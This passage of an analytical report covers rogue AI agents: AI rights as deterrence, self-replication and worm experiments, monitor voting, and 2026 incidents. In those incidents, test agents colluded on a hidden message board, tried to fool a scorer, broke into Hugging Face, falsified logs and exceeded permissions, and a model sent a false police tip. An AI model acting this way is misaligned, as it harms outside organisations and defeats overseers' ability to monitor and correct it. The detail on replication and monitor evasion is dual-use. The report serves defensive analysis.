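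An agent with rights would still look for profitable ways to break the law. Suppose it owns 10 units of wealth and can secretly commit a crime that gains it 10 more, but loses everything if defenders catch it. On average, it profits from the crime unless they catch it more than half the time. An agent that owns nothing would profit on average even if they caught it 99% of the time. Rights can therefore make monitoring a much better deterrent, but they can't replace it. And if the crime is releasing a pandemic, which wouldn't make an AI ill, catching half of the culprits is far from enough.

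Supporters of rights reply that people have conflicting aims too, and mostly live together peacefully because laws make cooperation worthwhile. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a war that would destroy 20% of all resources, with each side equally likely to win the rest. Each side can expect 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any peaceful division that gives each more than 40%.

But people also obey laws out of conscience, habit and a wish to fit in, and an AI may have none of these. Supporters reply that nobody is born respecting contracts. They argue that societies adopted property and contract law because it worked, and that an agent with similar problems would have similar reasons to respect it. This is fairly convincing for everyday theft and fraud, but much less so for rare crimes with enormous gains, where people's conscience and habits have probably done a lot to keep everyone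 safe.

An agent that complies today might also save money for a later revolt. Salib and Goldstein agree that rights would increase the risk if an AI used them to become so powerful that it had nothing to fear from a fight or to gain from trade. They would attach duties to the rights. For example, an AI could not improve its own capabilities without human oversight, or invest in weapons or political influence, and it might have to disclose what it used its computing power for. Penalties would depend on how much a violation helped the AI escape control, even if the violation had not yet caused harm.

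They also suggest making sure that AIs would lose a lot in a war with humans. In an emergency, humans could trigger a system that crippled the production of advanced chips, which might hurt AIs far more than people. This threat would be less of a deterrent to an agent that already had all the chips it needed.

Salib and Goldstein conclude that where rights make any difference, they are significantly more likely to reduce the risk than to increase it. This follows from their model, where conflict is practically certain without rights, so the worst that rights can do is postpone it until the AI is stronger. The conclusion is much weaker if defenders can contain a misaligned agent for years, because rights would then let a poor agent under control become richer. Salib and Goldstein reply that an AI that needs only money to become dangerous was never really under control, since it could also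 gain resources by persuading people to help it or by copying itself across the internet. But good monitoring makes both harder, and legal wealth would give the agent a way around that monitoring.

Today's agents also might not respond to such a bargain. Salib and Goldstein consider current systems too weak for rights to matter much, though they cite experiments in which models resisted attempts to change their goals, so some models do act as if their future matters. But an agent that cheats because its training rewarded high scores may not be weighing revolt against a salary, and a bank account might not change its behavior. The agent that took a gym-goer's place on a waitlist needed a rule against hacking the gym and some reason to follow it, rather than property rights.

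A government that offered rights would have to be careful about who got them. If every agent that escaped could claim a bank account, escape would become more attractive. If every misaligned model could claim one while still in use, developers would get a smaller return on the cost of training it. Salib and Goldstein doubt that companies would give bank accounts to obsolete, less aligned systems unless the law required it.

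### Would AIs defend property themselves?

The most hopeful reply to these objections is that AIs would want stable property rules out of self-interest. An AI that helped rob humans would weaken the rules that protect it from other AIs. Every model also eventually becomes obsolete, so it has a reason to support a system that doesn't rob the old. Younger people could easily vote to seize the savings of everyone over 80, but they don't, partly because they expect to be old themselves.

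AIs could protect one another's property and still take ours. Human conquerors have often respected property among themselves while seizing land from the people they defeated. AIs could distinguish themselves from humans at least as easily, and once human labor was worth very little, they might lose almost nothing by taking our property.

That is a strong objection if misaligned AIs hold most of the power. If they are a small minority, they can't change the rules by agreeing among themselves, because people and loyal AIs enforce those rules. A misaligned agent with savings would then have a selfish reason to keep the system running, and perhaps to report other rogue agents that threatened it.

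## What controlled tests show about replication and mixed groups of agents

Most arguments about rogue agents assume that the agents can keep themselves running and make copies of themselves without human help. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups tested how much of this AI models can do. Others tested how well a group of agents copes when some members are faulty or refuse to go along with the rest.

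### Testing the steps one at a time

RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK's AISI, splits replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, setting the model up on another computer, and keeping access to that computer. The tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing time from a cloud provider.

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families. A model needs only one success in ten attempts at each task, so one that succeeds on about 7% of single attempts would score 50%. This measure is fair for an agent that can fail unnoticed and try again, but it overstates what an agent could do if failing an identity check would get it reported.

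The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, tracks 11 of the 20 evaluations over time. The success rate rose from less than 5% for the best model of early 2023 to more than 60% for two models from summer 2025. Models were best at getting money and computing power and worst at setting up copies and keeping access. AISI had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

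A real agent would have to complete all the steps in sequence without anyone noticing. If there are four steps and each has an independent 60% chance of success, the chance of completing all four is 13%. At 90% per step it is 66%, so moderate progress on each step can make replication much more likely.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, a review from October 2026, calls the evidence on replication speculative. It compares RepliBench with an experiment by Pan and colleagues, in which an open-weight model copied itself in 70% of attempts after the researchers gave it direct access to the target computer. Neither involved sustained replication past realistic obstacles. But both date from 2025, and newer experiments have combined breaking into computers with copying.

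### Breaking in and copying in one run

Air and colleagues at the research organization Palisade gave agents a single instruction to break into a server and install a working AI model there. A run succeeded if the new copy answered questions. The open-weight Qwen models copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen3.5-122B instead.

| Model | Successes in runs without a refusal | Success rate | Success rate counting refusals as failures |
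|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 2 of 36 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 6 of 37 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 29 of 36 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 0 of 47 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 12 of 36 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (open-weight) | 9 of 47 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B (open-weight) | 16 of 48 | 33% | 27% |

Refusals offer some protection against people who order an agent to replicate, though the models refused inconsistently. An agent already trying to copy itself would not refuse, so the third column is the better guide to what a rogue agent could do.

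Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in every run without a refusal, but usually failed to get a copy working. This fits AISI's finding that models were weakest at the later steps. Opus 4.6 took control in 35 of its 36 runs and got a copy working in 29. Within nine months, installing the copy went from the main obstacle to a minor one, at least on these servers, and developers have since released stronger models.

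The copies could also attack further targets. In one demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a computer in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction. This one completed chain shows that such spread is possible, but does not show that it is reliable. If each step had a one-in-three chance of success, a chain of three would work only about 4% of the time.

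But an agent that fails can often try again. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Suppose every agent makes one attempt an hour, a third of attempts succeed, and each success adds one copy. Under Crawley and Tanaka's formula, the population grows unless defenders remove more than a third of it every hour. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intruder, a detection rate of well under 1% an hour.

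The population would still stop growing once it ran out of easy targets, which the experiment supplied. Each server had a single, simple flaw, no defensive software, and enough AI chips to run the model. It also stored login details where real websites rarely keep them, and the instruction named the target. Few servers on the open internet have suitable chips, and Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is probably finding ones that an agent can also break into, a search they didn't test.

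### Spreading through an office network

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, tested how far an agent could spread from one machine. They built a worm that used an open-weight model to plan a separate attack on each computer it found, and released it on an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 machines. In 15 seven-day runs, it took full control of an average of 23 machines and got copies of itself running on 20 of them, or 62% of the network.

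Only 44% of individual attempts to take over a machine succeeded, but the worm did well overall because different copies kept retrying the difficult machines. It also succeeded in 41 of 67 attempts on machines whose flaws became public only after the model's training ended, by using published information about those flaws. Patching one flaw would therefore not stop this worm if it could find another.

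Every machine had at least one flaw, though, and none ran antivirus software, intrusion detection or an active firewall. The researchers also gave the worm tools for installing copies, and let it use a shared pool of chips instead of setting up its own model on each captured machine. When they tested that setup step separately, it worked in 22 of 32 attempts. But they also deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect. A real network would offer fewer ways in and have people looking for intruders, so the 62% figure is weak evidence of how far such a worm would get against a competent security team.

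The experiment also shows that a rogue agent can use computers too weak to run a model. Only five of the 33 machines counted as having suitable chips, and the worm's copies on the others were designed to send their questions to a machine with such chips. This lets an agent spread much more widely, but it also makes the few powerful machines a good place for defenders to start, because removing the model from them would leave the other copies unable to plan.

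### Copying a model or copying a personality

An agent consists of a model and its instructions, memories and tools. The experiments above copied all of these. An agent can also copy only its instructions and memories, sometimes called its personality, and run them on a model that somebody else hosts.

| | Copying the model | Copying the personality |
|---|---|---|
| What moves | The weights, about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B, and the software to run them | Mostly text files |
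| What the copy needs | A computer with suitable AI chips | An account with a company that runs a model |
| Capability | That of an open-weight model, or of one whose weights the agent has stolen | That of the best model it can rent |
| Who can stop it | Whoever controls each computer | The companies that run the models |

A personality can move from one provider to another when it loses an account. If every provider cuts it off, it stops running unless it can switch to an open-weight model on its own hardware. It would then be harder to stop but probably less capable, since open-weight models lag behind the best hosted ones. Providers have a lot of power over such agents if they can recognize the agents and alert one another.

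*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), the longest test of agents like these, ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks. Five used hosted Claude, Gemini or GPT models, and the sixth used a small local model. Each kept its identity and memories in files that it could rewrite. The researchers removed a standard instruction against seeking self-preservation and told the agents that they were artificial life.

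The agents had to pay for their own computing from a starting balance of $600, and none earned enough to keep going. From May, the researchers kept them running with an allowance of $15 a day. In June, one agent sold a book of its essays to a stranger for $5. Masumori and colleagues conclude that a model can be good at solving problems people give it and still be much worse at finding the ones it must solve to survive.

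This is fairly good evidence that it was still very hard for agents to support themselves honestly in spring 2026, even with researchers opening accounts and repairing failures. It is weaker evidence about rogue agents, because stealing money or computing time could pay much better than selling essays. The researchers saw no attempts to seize resources or escape containment, but they watched the agents and could stop any of them. One agent ran a command with an access key from an unsolicited email before checking who had sent it, a mistake that could let investigators easily trap a rogue agent.

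The two kinds of copy may also change at different rates. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) points out that copying a file of weights produces an exact duplicate, so a population that grows this way doesn't evolve. Evolution would require models to build and train offspring that can differ from them. The study first tests this with models of up to 1.2 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth the size of Qwen3.5-122B. Personalities change much more easily. The OpenLife agents rewrote their own identity files and grew more distinct from one another over the first weeks. Findings from one captured personality may therefore not apply to copies that have run separately for months.

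### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An agent inside an AI company doesn't need to earn money or hijack a server, because the company already runs it on excellent hardware. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the conclusions of the resulting Frontier Risk Report.

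METR concluded that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. The agents could not have hidden a sizable one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. They were much weaker at stealth and strategy than at engineering.

METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or make it look finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. A rogue deployment would therefore be more likely to start as a way of cheating on an assignment than as an attempt to take over the company.

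The reassuring half of the conclusion depends on somebody starting an investigation. A small rogue deployment might last a long time if nobody suspected it. METR also expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible "in the coming months". It published the report in May, and in July OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The break-in fits METR's warning, but it doesn't show that the agents could have survived a determined shutdown.

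The March assessment is now old for this field, and METR carried out a second one between August and October. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warned in a METR blog post, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that the skills involved in AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Companies should therefore not assume that the limits METR found in March still hold.

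### How many traitors a group can outvote

Suppose a group of AI monitors has to agree on whether to cut off a suspicious agent, and some of the monitors are secretly on its side. In 1980 the computer scientists Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that n members can be sure of agreeing despite f traitors only if

n ≥ 3f + 1

A group of four can therefore cope with one traitor, and a group of 100 can cope with 33. Computer scientists call such a traitor a Byzantine fault, after a later version of the problem in which Byzantine generals besiege a city.

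Three monitors can't reliably agree on a verdict if one of them is a traitor. Suppose monitor A sends its verdict to B and C, which then tell each other what A sent. B receives "cut it off" from A, but C reports that A said "leave it alone". Either A or C is lying, and B can't tell which. B has to follow A in case A is honest, and so does C. But if A is the traitor and sent them different verdicts, B and C end up disagreeing. With a fourth monitor, each of the three recipients can compare three reports and follow the majority.

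If nobody can forge signatures, the honest members can agree however many traitors there are, as long as messages arrive within a known time. B could show C the verdict that A had signed, and A's two contradictory verdicts would expose it. If messages can be late by an unknown amount, the limit on traitors goes back to just under a third of the members, even with signatures. AI monitors should therefore sign their verdicts, which takes little compute, but builders shouldn't rely on signatures alone.

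The theorem is encouraging because it shows that a group can tolerate almost a third of its members being traitors, even if they conspire and lie as cleverly as possible. But if 40 of 100 monitors run on one model and that model is misaligned, the group is over the limit. The theorem also guarantees only that honest monitors agree, and they could all agree on the wrong verdict.

### Faulty and stubborn members

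In most teams of language models, the agents talk to one another rather than follow a strict voting procedure, and one agent's mistake can mislead the rest. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024), by Huang and colleagues, measured the damage in six systems, on four kinds of task, by inserting errors into some agents' messages.

Huang and colleagues found that performance fell least, by 5.5%, in teams where one agent directed two others that could also talk to each other. It fell by 10.5% and 23.7% in teams organized in two other ways. The researchers then let agents challenge one another's work and added an inspector to review and correct messages. With these changes, teams recovered from up to 96.4% of the errors.

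So a sensible structure can keep the harm from ordinary mistakes fairly small. But a fall in average performance is a steady loss, and it doesn't show the worst thing a faulty agent could do. An agent that lies deliberately could lie only once, on the decision that matters most. An inspector helps only if it is trustworthy and doesn't share the faulty agent's blind spots.

A minority can also change what the majority does. *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024), by Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, studied this with a naming game. Agents meet in pairs, each picks a name from a list, and the pair succeeds if the names match. After the group has settled on one name, the researchers add committed agents that always pick a different one.

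They count the old convention as overturned once 95% of recent meetings succeed again. The number of meetings checked is three times the number of agents, so a group of 40 needs 114 successes in the last 120. The tipping share is the smallest share of committed agents that achieves this within a fixed number of rounds. They measured it separately for each model. For one model, Llama-3-70B, they also compared a name that its groups tend to favor with one they don't, because a minority succeeds more easily if the group already leans its way. In 2018, Damon Centola and colleagues found that about 25% was enough in groups of 20 to 30 people.

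A simple model with invented rules shows why there is a tipping point. Suppose each ordinary agent in a large group uses whichever name most of its last five partners used. If 10% of agents are committed to a new name, the share of agents using it stalls at about 11%. If 20% are committed, enough ordinary agents happen to have at least three of them among their last five partners to raise the share to 25%. This wins over more agents, and after about eight rounds most of the group uses the new name.

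A convention about which name to use is harmless, but whether agents report a colleague that breaks the rules is also partly a convention. If a committed minority could persuade the others to stay silent, monitoring would get worse without any change to the agents' models. Crawley and Tanaka list recruiting agents that are already running as one way a misaligned population can grow, and cite the Hugging Face attack as an example. Safety habits may be harder for a minority to change than names, because developers train models to keep them.

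Real deployments can also be far larger than these experiments. Crawley and Tanaka mention that OpenAI recently ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematics problem. Suppose such a deployment consists of 500 teams of 20, and 100 of the agents, or 1%, are committed to a bad practice. If they are spread evenly, no team has more than one, but if they are concentrated in 20 teams, each of those teams has five, or 25%, which could be enough to win over the other 300 agents in them. Developers can reduce this risk by mixing models within each team and moving agents between teams, so that a single faulty model never makes up a quarter of any team.

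## What monitoring caught and missed in the incidents of 2026

The researchers in the tests described above started the agents themselves and knew what to look for. In 2026, agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted on the real internet in ways nobody had planned, and the companies had to work out afterward what happened. These incidents are the best evidence so far of how well monitoring works when nobody expects trouble.

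### Who can see what an agent does

An agent's developer can usually monitor it better than anyone else can, because the developer can record every action and read the agent's chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. But the developer can do this only on computers it controls, so it can't monitor an open-weight model that somebody downloads and runs at home.

Everyone else sees fragments:

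| Observer | What it can see | What it usually can't see | What it saw of the July attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Instructions, reasoning and actions | Copies that run elsewhere | Several warning signs, but its reasoning monitors were off for these tests |
| Cloud host | Who rents a computer, how hard it works, where it sends traffic | What the work is for | Little, until Hugging Face got in touch |
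| Attacked organization | Logins, commands and data leaving its machines | Who sent the agent, and why | Thousands of actions, but not which model was behind them |
| Payment firm | Who pays whom, and how much | Anything an agent takes without paying | Probably nothing, since the agents used OpenAI's computers and other people's accounts |
| Public | Damage and announcements | Anything that nobody announces | Nothing until July 16 |

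Each observer sees only part of what happens, so it matters a lot whether they share what they see. OpenAI and Hugging Face did so a week after the attack ended.

### What the agents wanted from Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. Each agent had to attack one program through a particular flaw and bring back a piece of data as proof. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of these agents, with some safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability.

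*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the fullest account of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They found that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an unreleased research model, which OpenAI had trained to be very persistent. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public.

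Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of the company's models. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents later discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was almost 50 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

On July 8, an agent stuck on one of these tasks left a request for help where other agents could find it. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but 53 of them had posted 1,188 messages within three hours. By July 13, about 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board.

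The agents soon worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read the published paper about the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the answer. They began looking for ways to fool the scorer, and some thought Hugging Face might hold clues about how it worked. Wijk and colleagues believe fooling the scorer mattered more to the agents than stealing answers, whereas OpenAI puts more emphasis on the search for solutions.

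In fact, OpenAI's scorer had no such check. The agents could have gotten full marks by handing in the answers they already had, so the attack gained them nothing. Defenders trying to predict what an indifferent agent will go after can easily guess money and computing power, but Hugging Face could not have guessed that hundreds of agents would attack it because they had misunderstood how their answers would be scored.

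### How many joined, and what they did

About 700 agents took part in the attack. They were at most about 3.5% of the agents OpenAI launched, if "tens of thousands" means at least 20,000. But on July 11, when the attack took off, over 90% of the 533 agents then active on the message board quickly joined in.

Those agents weren't a random sample, because most had found the board while already looking for a way to cheat, but they also influenced one another. One agent paused after recognizing that it had no authority to attack an outside company, then carried on when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Some agents recruited others to run experiments that would probably ruin the recruits' scores but teach the group something. A few refused to take part, including one that reasoned that the attack was "clearly unethical."

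In July, agents with different tasks trusted one another almost at once. This is evidence against the argument by Karnofsky's critics that AIs would struggle to conspire because they have no good reason to trust one another. The evidence is weak for AIs from rival companies, because most of the agents were copies of one model, which OpenAI had trained to work with other agents. But it strongly suggests that a developer can't assume copies of its own model will stay independent.

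According to OpenAI, the agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling part of one server to having administrative access to several groups of servers in less than 13 hours. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* adds that the agents opened five datasets containing test solutions. Hugging Face found no unauthorized changes to the software it publishes, and the models and data its customers use were unaffected.

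The agents had enough access to do far more damage than they did. Fortune (2026) reports that most of their roughly 17,600 recorded actions failed, and quotes a Hugging Face employee who thought the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

### The warnings OpenAI had

The first message between isolated agents at OpenAI dates from May 12, eight weeks before the attack. During a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it. By May 26, agents in training had also reached the internet without permission. An internal team noticed the messages and the internet access around that time.

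On June 26, agents in a cybersecurity test took control of an internal service that supplied them with software. A security alert went off the next day. The on-call staff traced it to the test and found that the agents were using the service as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 4, the agents' heavy use crashed the service. OpenAI then investigated, found the intrusion and rebuilt the service, which incidentally erased the messages. It restarted the tests on July 7, and the agents had a new message board the next day.

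Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure to notice some warnings and a failure to act on others. The second seems more important. OpenAI had an eyewitness report in May and a correctly traced alert in June, but the leaders in charge of the July response still didn't know that the message board existed or why it mattered.

OpenAI already had AI systems that read other models' chains of thought for signs of trouble, but it wasn't using them on these tests. It estimates that the current version of this monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly in their reasoning and rarely tried to mislead human reviewers. But OpenAI made it after the event, when it knew what to look for. An alert would also have achieved nothing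 if the staff had responded as they did in June.

Staff have an understandable reason to dismiss alerts. Suppose a monitor watches 50,000 agents, catches 90% of those that misbehave and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. On a day when 1,200 agents misbehave, about 96% of its alerts are correct. On a quiet day, when five misbehave, it produces about 50 false alarms, and about one alert in twelve is correct. Staff who have worked through many quiet days tend to assume that the next alert is false too.

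Under OpenAI's new rule for the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Half an hour would have been quick enough in July, when the agents took most of a day to get from their first access to broad control. The rule will be easier to follow if staff can pause a few agents instead of a whole experiment.

### How Hugging Face noticed

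Hugging Face had much less information than OpenAI but acted sooner. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company uses language models to sort through security signals, and that a combination of these signals revealed the intrusion. The agents first read data from one of the company's servers early on Saturday, July 11. Their last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, about two and a half days later.

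Hugging Face could have responded to the attack sooner. Several of its security systems had picked up signs of the attack, noze reports, but the alerts did not get the priority they deserved. According to techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, the warning did not reach the staff on call. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

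Weak signals are more useful in combination because they rarely coincide by chance. Suppose each of five minor warnings appears on 10% of ordinary days. Investigating each one separately would waste a lot of time. But if the warnings are independent, all five will appear together on only one ordinary day in 100,000. In practice, one busy customer might set off several at once, so they would coincide more often than that, but all five together are still much stronger evidence than any one alone.

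Hugging Face then had to reconstruct what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but they refused because their safeguards couldn't distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it ran on its own computers, and finished in hours what would usually take days. AI companies could prevent some of these refusals by approving security teams for access before an attack.

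OpenAI and Hugging Face didn't know they were investigating the same attack. When Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, it didn't know which model was responsible. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the attackers had reached any of its data. OpenAI didn't find Hugging Face passwords among its agents' files until July 20, after an alert about its own network. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those passwords because of the attack. If the companies had had a routine way to compare stolen passwords, they might have found the match a week earlier.

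### What ended the attack

At about 1:30 a.m. UTC on July 12, a large share of the agents on the message board stopped running, including the most important organizers. Wijk and colleagues think that some outside process killed them unexpectedly, but they don't know what it was. The attack slowed sharply. On July 13, Hugging Face locked out the agents that remained and had Modal, a cloud company, cut off a customer's application that they were using as a base. (techtrenches.dev dates containment to July 16, but that was the day of the announcement.)

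OpenAI's monitoring played no part in ending the attack. If the organizers had kept running, Hugging Face would probably have faced a much more active opponent on Monday. But many ordinary agents stopped at the same moment as the organizers, so nobody can tell how much the loss of the organizers mattered. The incident therefore doesn't establish that defenders should go after organizers first, even though a single agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the message board while it was active.

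Meanwhile, agents were still breaking into OpenAI's own network. On July 19, they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and a security alert finally led to a full investigation. Within a day, OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face incident, which fits METR's conclusion in the spring that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an active search. Removing the agents took longer. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down everything that used the research model's family, but then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29.

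### How reliable the account is

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. Their data covers just over 90% of the relevant activity on the message board. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove confidential details, though they report no important removals beyond those they mention. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

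They also had to rely on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long. Copies of the same model had joined the attack. The model made errors, often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and produced over a thousand pages of analysis, far more than three people could check. They saw no sign that it lied to them but couldn't rule that out. They warn that it may have made the agents look better coordinated, or better intentioned, than they were.

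Some agents falsified parts of the records of their own actions, so monitoring needs at least one set of records that agents can't alter. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts, while OpenAI states that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Both can be right only if the monitors use different records from the ones the investigators read.

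The investigation didn't cover how the behavior arose in training, whether similar incidents had happened before, or how far the intrusion went. The public depends on the two companies for information about the extent of the damage, although OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings.

### Anthropic's disclosure

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed its own incidents in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. During tests and internal work, its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had run into a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal tests.

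In July, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

A single false message is much harder to notice than a swarm of agents. At OpenAI, the agents were so active in early July that they crashed a service, which led to the first serious investigation. A less active group might have continued for longer, so developers can't rely on unusual volume to reveal trouble and also have to check samples of ordinary-looking work. The spam label is more encouraging because it shows that a website can limit the harm from a false message without knowing that an AI sent it.

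### How long detection took

The delays in these incidents range from a day to about two months:

| Incident | Who noticed, and when | Time from start to notice | Time from start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages between isolated OpenAI agents, from May 12 | OpenAI team, late May | About two weeks | About eight weeks |
| Agents take over an internal OpenAI service, June 26 | OpenAI security alert, June 27 | One day | Nine days |
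| Intrusion at Hugging Face, from July 11 | Hugging Face, by July 13 | At most two and a half days | Two and a half days |
| The same intrusion | OpenAI, July 20 | Nine days | Already over |
| Renewed intrusion into OpenAI's network, from July 13 | OpenAI security alert, July 19 | Six days | About a week |
| False tip to Philadelphia police, July | Anthropic | About two months to detect and report | Over once the model had sent it |

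Hugging Face was faster than the ten-day median mentioned earlier for companies. At OpenAI, most of the delay in the first two cases came after someone had noticed.

In the earlier model of arrivals, growth and removal, only the total delay matters. If defenders take nine days on average to remove a rogue agent, they remove about 11% a day, which is enough to contain a population that grows by 5% a day. If they take eight weeks, they remove less than 2% a day, and the population keeps growing. OpenAI could have cut its delay in June from nine days to one without buying a new monitoring system.

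### Counting incidents and setting traps

Outsiders mostly learn of such incidents from public reports. The best-known attempt to add them up is the Loss of Control Observatory's count of more than 300 incidents in July. In such a count, a false police tip and an attack by 700 agents are one incident each. The count also misses incidents that companies haven't yet disclosed. The police tip, for example, happened in July, but no count published before October could have included it.

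A second, independent count would help estimate how many incidents the Observatory misses. Suppose the Observatory lists 300 incidents in a month, another group lists 100, and 50 appear on both lists. The Observatory has found half of the other group's incidents, so it has probably found about half of all incidents, which would make the total about 600. The true total is probably higher, because both groups tend to find the most conspicuous incidents.

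Decoys can reveal agents that nobody has reported. A decoy is a fake server, account or password with no legitimate use, so anyone who tries to use it is probably an intruder. Researchers can put decoy servers on the open internet and look for visitors that behave like language models. This samples attacks without relying on companies to disclose them, but it misses agents that directly attack a chosen victim.

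Companies can also use decoys inside their own networks. *SEC536*, a course from the security training organization SANS, recommends using them liberally, since agents can't easily tell a decoy from the real thing. It notes that the early signs of the July attack were each too weak to set off a serious alert, whereas even one access to a decoy is a strong signal. One agent in July found 14 working Hugging Face passwords. If one in 20 exposed passwords were a decoy, an agent that tried 14 would have about a 51% chance of setting off an alarm. Agents may learn to recognize decoys, but they will then have to spend time checking each password before using it.

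### A step toward takeover or a badly run test?

In August, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, called the attack more than halfway to an AI takeover. Others see it more as evidence about OpenAI's methods. Vishal Misra blames the agents' training and lax security. Horatau (2026), in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, similarly blames a failure of security operations. Horatau points out that supposedly isolated agents all had access to the same service, and that security engineers have known about this kind of mistake for over 30 years.

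There is good evidence for Misra's explanation. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training, it found that the model had sometimes earned rewards by tampering with its surroundings, and had done so more often as one training run progressed. This isn't very reassuring, because it means OpenAI had trained unwanted behavior into the model without noticing, and every copy had the same tendency.

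Horatau is right that better isolation would probably have stopped this attack. OpenAI also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure when they had the instructions and controls that its customers' versions have. If the same reduction had applied in the July tests, there would have been about seven attackers instead of 700, perhaps too few to organize. But the experiments are preliminary, and a rogue agent running elsewhere would not have these controls.

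Cotra's description is harder to assess because "halfway" could mean several things. Suppose a takeover requires ten steps and agents have shown they can manage six. The chance of completing the other four is 1 in 10,000 if each has a 10% chance of success, but about 41% if each has an 80% chance. The July agents coordinated, recruited others and broke into a well-defended company without human direction. They had not shown that they could survive without OpenAI's computers, and most disappeared when something stopped their runs.

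Both readings fit indifferent goals. An agent that wants only a passing score has no reason either to harm Hugging Face or to spare it. One agent, which had organized much of the effort to fool the scorer, sent others to look for a link between Hugging Face's systems and the test. When they found none, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. An agent that wanted power for its own sake would hardly have given up such valuable access. But OpenAI found that some agents stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access that might be useful to the group. If agents often do this, even a trivial goal could lead them to gain a lot of power, which is the best argument for Cotra's reading.

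The agents in these incidents were in company tests or internal use, and their developers could shut them down once they understood what was going on. Nobody has yet had to find and stop a similar group running on its own hardware. Dario Amodei was describing something closer to that in September 2026, when he warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months, or between March and September 2027.

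The July attack makes part of this forecast believable. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, then by early 2027 anyone may be able to download a model about as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol was in July. Matching the research model that led the attack might take a little longer. But 700 agents spent days attacking one company, using computers that OpenAI paid for, and most of what they tried failed. To take over the internet, a swarm would have to break into thousands of organizations, find its own chips and keep going while defenders worked to remove it. March 2027 therefore looks too early for a lasting takeover, though not for an attack that seriously damages many companies at once.

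## What crisis exercises and response plans show about containment

Nobody has yet had to contain a large group of rogue agents running on computers their developer didn't control. For now, the best evidence on containment comes from written plans and crisis exercises, in which people act out a response. These are weaker evidence than real incidents, but they can show what a government would lack on the first day.

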